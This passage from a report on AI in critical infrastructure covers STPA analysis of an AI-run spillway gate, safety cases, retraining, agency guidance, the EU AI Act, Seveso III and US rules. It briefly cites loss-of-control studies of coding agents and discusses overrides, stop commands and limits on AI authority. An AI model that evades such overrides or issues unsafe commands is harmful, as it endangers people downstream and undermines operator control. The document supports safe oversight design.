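Some floods are too large for any override of this kind to handle. If the gates can pass at most 2,000 cubic metres a second and 2,500 flow in, the reservoir gains 500 cubic metres a second even with every gate open. Only releasing water earlier could have helped, and that decision depends on a forecast. The dam's safety then depends partly on the AI or person who made the forecast, and the standards are little help in proving that a forecast is reliable.

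Physical design can remove much of this dependence. TR 5469 cites an order of priority from IEC 61508, in which inherently safe design comes first, then protective devices, and finally information for users. A large open spillway counts as inherently safe design because it works without a command.

Power grids can lack a quick safe state too, as the disconnections in Spain showed.

### STPA and the spillway gate

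Deciding what the override must prevent is a separate task. The HAZOP study and bow-tie diagram in the reservoir section start from deviations and failed barriers. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even if every component works. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI may operate exactly as it was trained and still create a hazard.

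The analysis has four steps. For a spillway gate that an AI operates, they could look like this:

1. The team names the losses to prevent, such as deaths downstream or the failure of the dam, and the hazardous states that lead to them. Here these are a reservoir that is too high and a river that rises too fast.
2. It draws the control structure: who or what sends commands to the gate, and what information comes back.
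3. It asks how each command could be unsafe.
4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about.

STPA sorts unsafe commands into four types.

| Type of unsafe command | Example for the gate | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The AI keeps the gate closed although the reservoir has only just enough room left | The override starts opening the gate at that point |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The AI opens the gate while people are fishing below the dam | Sirens sound before the gate moves |
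| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI opens the gate before the next dam downstream has made room | The AI waits for confirmation from that dam, up to a set water level |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI stops at 900 cubic metres a second when inflow is 1,500, or keeps releasing after the flood has passed | The release continues to rise until the water level stops rising, and falls once inflow drops |

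The first two rules can conflict. If the sirens fail during a flood, the gate may have to open without them, so the team has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

The fourth step can reveal problems that do not involve a fault. Suppose inflow is 1,500 cubic metres a second and the AI orders the release to rise from 500 to 1,500. The gate controller correctly limits the increase, so after an hour the release is 900 and the reservoir is gaining 600 a second. If the AI assumes that its order has already taken full effect, it calculates:

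inflow = 1,500 + 600 = 2,100 cubic metres a second

The AI then orders a release of 2,100, which would send 600 more downstream than is flowing into the reservoir. The gauge, the gate and the limiter all work as designed. Giving the AI the measured release instead of the ordered one would fix the problem.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to examine coding agents inside an AI company. They set aside HAZOP partly because it assumes that each part of the process has a clear intended function. A spillway gate mostly has one, so a dam operator could use both methods. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same material. STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the team needs another method to assign a safety integrity level to each rule.

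### Safety cases

A safety case uses this evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The IET recommends one for AI and lists ten "pillars" to support it, including hazard analysis, data, human factors and maintenance. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it shows which claim carries the weight. Suppose a company claims that a column with a learned controller will overfill no more than once in 10,000 years. If its only evidence about the controller is four years without an upset, the 95% bound is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 upsets a year. Leaving the operator out of the calculation, the trip may then fail no more than:

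0.0001 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.00013, or about once in 7,500 demands

That requires a level 3 trip. If the company could justify 0.1 upsets a year, the best rate that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary controller, the trip could fail once in 1,000 demands, which is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. So a company with little evidence about its AI can still make a good safety case if it pays for a more reliable trip. The case also has to show that the trip has its own sensor.

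### Retraining as a change

A safety case applies to one version of a system. IEC (2010), the current software part of IEC 61508, includes requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software. Engineers can often trace which functions a changed line of conventional software affects and concentrate the new tests on those. Retraining can change every parameter of a neural network, so an improvement in summer operation might make the controller worse in winter. It is safest to assume that engineers have to repeat all the earlier tests.

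Retraining also restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless engineers show that the new version behaves like the old one. A company that retrains once a year never collects more than 8,760 hours on any version. Even a full year without a dangerous failure supports an upper bound of only three such failures a year. A model that learns continuously has no fixed version to test, which is why TR 5469 allows continuous learning only at level D.

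Changes to the plant, such as new sensors, a different raw material or higher throughput, can invalidate the safety evidence even if the model stays the same, so they need a review too. The IET recommends keeping the data, algorithms, software libraries and hardware under the same version control, which also lets staff return to the last approved version if a new one performs badly.

A change to a language-model agent's written instructions needs the same approval as a change to the control software. In Rosenthal's distillation experiment, changing one line of the instructions stopped the model's targets from drifting, and a one-line change could just as easily cause such a drift. If the agent runs on an outside company's model, the plant also needs a contract that bars the supplier from replacing that model without notice.

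## Official guidance, law and proposals for AI in critical infrastructure

Few official rules specifically address AI that controls equipment such as valves or gates. The most detailed text is voluntary guidance. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for infrastructure start in December 2027 and only partly cover dams and chemical plants. Older rules on dams, grids and hazardous chemicals apply whatever software a site uses.

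### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published principles for using AI in operational technology. The US National Security Agency's announcement, NSA (2025), highlights six measures, including adopting AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. CISA and ASD's ACSC, which wrote the guidance with seven partner agencies, advise companies to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before turning to AI.

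Much of the guidance concerns failures that can happen without an attack. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as its input data gradually diverges from its training data, for example after a change to the production process. Operators may not notice when this becomes dangerous. Language models can also invent plausible but false information. The agencies therefore write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

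The guidance does not define "safety decision". The term could cover only what a safety instrumented system does, in which case an AI agent could still adjust production while separate interlocks protect the plant. It could also include advice on how much water to release before a storm. This wider reading fits the agencies' reasoning better, because false information can cause a dam operator to make a wrong decision as easily as it can cause a shutdown system to fail.

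The agencies also ask operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a dangerous fault is present in one hour out of 1,000, and a model detects 99% of those hours but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 10,000 hours it produces:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The model is right 99% of the time, but only about one alarm in 11 is real, so operators may start to ignore the alarms.

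One worked example in the guidance is weaker. It assesses a fictional AI meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, even though a missed failure could be far more dangerous.

### Oversight, fallback and lost skills

Under the guidance, companies should keep an inventory of every AI component and log its inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell which commands it gave.

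An AI's recommendations can go through a plant's existing approval process, but CISA and ASD's ACSC urge more caution with AI that acts directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. They also say companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before conventional automation or manual control takes over, and should add instructions for bypassing the AI to their safety procedures.

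The agencies prefer that companies send data out of the control network to a separate AI that has no permanent access back into it. That suits a forecasting model, but the controller at Yokkaichi has to send commands to its valves. The agencies tell companies to "limit" such control without a person in the loop, but do not ban it.

It also recommends continually refining models with new plant data, although each retrained version needs its own safety evidence.

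Heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that operators need when the AI fails. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, similarly advises water utilities to train operators to question a model's output.

Real failures give operators too little practice. If an AI hands back control twice a year at a plant with five shift crews, each crew takes over about once every two and a half years. Drilling each crew every three months would give it ten times as much practice. The conventional controller also needs testing, because its settings may be out of date if engineers have modified the plant since the AI took over.

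All of this is voluntary. Much therefore depends on what private companies choose to do, since they make up 80% of infrastructure owners and operators in the United States, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. Deliberate attacks on utilities add to the risk, and AI is making them cheaper and easier, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

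### What a stop command has to reach

Switching off an AI does not necessarily cancel the work it has already ordered. Gleb Tsipursky makes this point in the title of a November 2026 guest column for Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. The column responds to a framework for using AI that Charlotte Water, a US utility, developed with its employees.

Suppose that at 18:00 an AI agent at a sewage works schedules a pump to start at 02:00. The pump will send 300 cubic metres an hour into a tank with 900 cubic metres of free space. Operators switch the agent off at 20:00, but the schedule is stored in the supervisory system. The pump starts anyway, and the tank overflows at 05:00, nine hours after the operators switched off the agent.

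To stop such an agent completely, operators would need to:

1. Withdraw its permission to send commands, so that the stop works even if the agent ignores it.
2. Cancel its waiting tasks, including those held in other software or passed to other agents.
3. Decide which half-finished actions to complete. Cancelling a command to close a spillway gate, for example, could leave the gate open and the river dangerously high.
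4. Replace any unsafe set points it has left in the local controllers.
5. Check the plant's actual state with measurements.
6. Hand control to a named operator or a conventional controller.

Staff have to decide on the third step before an emergency, because the right choice depends on the equipment. They also need to leave the interlocks and safety instrumented systems running throughout.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

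The AI Act imposes its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems. The infrastructure entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act classes these systems as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale (*Recital 55*).

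In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified what a safety component is. An AI system is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation does not count optimisation, efficiency or automation as safety functions.

This leaves the status of an AI controller unclear. A controller that fills a tank efficiently has no safety function, but its failure could endanger people, so the second half of the definition may cover it. *Recital 55* suggests otherwise, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. An AI alarm on the tank could therefore face stricter duties than the AI controller that fills it.

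For the entry to apply, a government must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows where the boundary might lie.

| Use of AI | Draft classification |
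|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Linking water levels to lock management for road traffic during floods | High-risk |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | Not high-risk |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, where errors can affect stability | Not high-risk |
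| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | Not high-risk |

The Commission's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. In one, anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but another excludes anomaly detection that a human operator checks. The Commission also excludes outage warnings, partly because a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which can be worse than false ones, as the failure of alarm software in Ohio showed in 2003.

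### Duties, dates and environmental harm

AGORA's *EU AI Act* lists duties for high-risk AI that cover accuracy, cyber security, evaluation, monitoring, transparency and registration. The provider, usually the company that develops the AI, must manage the system's risks throughout its life and design it to keep logs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. At a reservoir in flood, another controller or a person must therefore be ready to keep operating the gates if someone stops the AI.

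The company that uses the AI must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. Providers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, and the Act does not require an outside inspection like the one Global Hydro's wear monitor underwent.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

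Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald notes an exception for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. New units of an existing type are also exempt if their design is unchanged. The recital on this exemption does not mention retraining, which can change how a controller behaves without changing its documented design.

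The definition of a safety component mentions people and property but not the environment. If an AI failure could kill fish in a river without endangering anyone's health or property, that danger alone would not make the AI high-risk. The Commission's sewage example is also limited to overflows that affect drinking water, so it would not cover an AI that predicted overflows into the sea, like the one at Vigo in 2025.

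If a system is already classed as high-risk, the Act requires its provider to report serious incidents, including those that cause "serious harm to property or the environment". The provider generally has 15 days to report, but only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act does not state how much environmental damage counts as serious.

### Dams, chemical plants and Seveso III

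An AI at a hydropower dam or drinking-water reservoir could come under the entries for electricity or water supply. An AI at a dam used only for flood control probably falls outside them, because the dam supplies neither. None of the Commission's draft examples involves a dam.

Chemical production is not on the infrastructure list either, but AI in a chemical plant can still be high-risk under a separate rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that this rule covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Pressure equipment is one of the regulated product groups, so an AI that served as the safety device on a pressure vessel could qualify. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, with a separate shutdown system, probably would not. For machinery, the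 July amendment moves the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law.

The main EU law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town that a reactor accident contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It applies to sites that hold more than set amounts of dangerous substances. For petrol and similar fuels, the threshold is 2,500 tonnes, and stricter duties apply from 25,000 tonnes. Tank 912 at Buncefield could hold about 4,400 tonnes, which alone exceeds the lower threshold.

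The Seveso III directive requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit the harm to people and the environment. Larger sites must also prepare a safety report and emergency plans. Operators must review their safety documents before making a change that could significantly affect accident hazards. The directive does not mention AI, but handing control of a reactor's temperature to a neural network could be such a change.

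| | AI Act | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a site or system under the law | The AI's purpose, or the danger if it fails | The amount of dangerous substances on site |
| Who has most of the duties | The AI's provider | The site's operator |
| Environmental damage that triggers a report | "Serious harm", with no size given | For example, 10 km of river, or one hectare of a lake or aquifer |
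| Dams | Possible if they supply water or electricity | Not covered for the water they hold |
| Start of the main duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force |

For a chemical plant, Seveso III currently gives much stronger protection than the AI Act, because it covers the whole site and treats environmental damage as a harm in its own right. But it contains no guidance for inspectors on how to judge a learned controller. Flood-control dams have less protection under EU law because the EU has no common dam-safety law and leaves the subject to member states.

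### US rules for dams, grids and chemical plants

The main US federal safety rules for dams, power grids and chemical plants are general and set no specific tests for AI.

FERC regulates most non-federal hydropower dams. Its 2021 revision of the dam-safety rules requires independent engineers to inspect the larger or more hazardous ones every five years. Every ten years, they must also analyse how each dam could fail and how likely that is. An AI that operates the gates would belong in this analysis, but FERC does not specify how to test it. State agencies regulate most other dams.

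The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid. An Energy Central commentary notes that almost all of NERC's standards for protecting grid control systems predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. The commentary adds that utilities still can't use AI wherever they like. NERC also requires certified operators and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. A company that used AI for the assessment would remain responsible for it. State regulators oversee most local distribution lines, including those that PG&E shuts off in high winds.

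Two US federal rules cover chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its process safety rule, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding area through its risk management programme. At the more hazardous sites, both require a hazard analysis at least every five years and a written review before a company changes its process technology or equipment. Installing an AI controller would normally need such a review, but the rules do not state what evidence would be enough. The EPA tightened its rule in 2024, then announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the changes.

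Both rules exempt the kind of petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield. OSHA's rule leaves out flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised storage tanks, and the EPA's leaves out petrol stored for distribution as motor fuel. In 2009 a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at a depot in Puerto Rico, and federal investigators later recommended bringing such depots under the rules. While the exemptions remain, a company could put an AI in charge of filling such a tank without the review that either rule requires at a chemical plant. Separate oil-spill rules require containment around the tank, but this only helps once petrol has escaped.

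### Caution, limited authority or early resilience

The agencies that issued the joint guidance start by asking whether a plant needs AI at all. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) accept that operators are adopting AI and ask how much authority it should have. They argue that for safety-critical or irreversible actions, its authority should by default be "limited, observable, reversible". An AI might begin with read-only access and gain permissions in stages, with a fixed fallback and a requirement that a person approve specified actions.

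Thapa and colleagues also argue that a formal right to override an AI does not give people real control, and that companies have to design, practise and maintain that control. They propose measuring how long it takes to contain unsafe behaviour from the moment it starts, including the time spent checking and understanding the alarm, getting approval and acting.

The longer it takes to stop the flow into a fuel tank, the more free space the tank needs. At the highest flow on the night of the Buncefield accident, the tank would need 30 cubic metres of free space for an automatic shutoff that takes two minutes. If people need 20 minutes to detect the problem, agree on a response and close the valve, it would need 300 cubic metres, or 5% of its capacity.

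Some actions are hard to make reversible. An operator can close a dam gate after opening it, but cannot bring back the released water. A limit on how fast the release can increase therefore protects people better than an undo function.

The review drew on 226 sources, mostly about security. It linked 157 to new attack and defence capabilities, but only 40 to who controls the outcome and 23 to failures that spread between systems. Its case for limiting AI's authority therefore rests more on engineering reasoning than on measured results from working plants.

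Pendleton and colleagues are most concerned with timing. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled to secure them ever since. They expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. They therefore call for resilience measures now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive, and argue that investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost.

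The Carnegie paper also points out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. If an operator relied on a remote AI to restart the grid after a blackout, for example, the AI might be unavailable until the power returned.

Acting early has risks too. The EU set its original deadline before the technical standards were ready, then had to postpone it by 16 months. This problem is a stronger objection to detailed rules about AI models than to basic resilience measures, because separate sensors, backup power and practice in manual control remain useful whichever model a plant installs.

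The three positions are compatible but raise different questions about the controller at Yokkaichi. Under the agencies' guidance, the company should justify letting AI move the valves without approval. By Thapa and colleagues' standard, the design looks fairly good, because the AI controls only two valves within fixed limits and operators can take over. Pendleton and colleagues' argument raises the question of whether staff will still be able to run the column by hand in ten years. Running it manually for one week a year would test this and keep them in practice, but would give up about 2% of the annual steam savings.
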